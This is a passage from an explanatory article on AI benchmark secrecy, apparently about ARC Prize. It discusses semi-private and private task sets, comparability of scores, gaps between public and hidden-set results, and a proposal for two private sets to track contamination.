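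Keeping tasks secret also makes it harder to test the strongest models. The organisers can test a closed model on the private tasks, which are the most secure, only if its developer hands over the model or they send out the tasks. The best-known models therefore get scores only on the semi-private set, and every new test sends those tasks to a company's servers again. The organisers can ask a company not to keep them, but outsiders can't verify that it has complied. Contestants' programs run on the private set, but with strict limits on computing power, so a contest score of 72.56% and a leaderboard score of 70.3% are not directly comparable.

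When private tasks are designed to be unlike the public ones, a gap between the two scores is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Exposure to the public games may have raised its score on them, or the semi-private games may have been harder, as the designers intended. Comparing the number of actions with a human baseline corrects for the length of a level, but not fully for how hard the rules are to work out.

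Human results could help distinguish between these explanations. In ARC Prize's tests, people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Publishing the same overall figure for each hidden set would show how much harder those games are for people, without revealing what the games contain.

A benchmark could also have two private sets. The designers would draw one at random from the same pool as the public tasks, so a growing gap between scores on this set and on the public tasks would show that the public tasks were becoming less reliable as a test of unseen tasks. They would make the other set different from the public tasks, to test whether a system can do kinds of tasks it has not practised.
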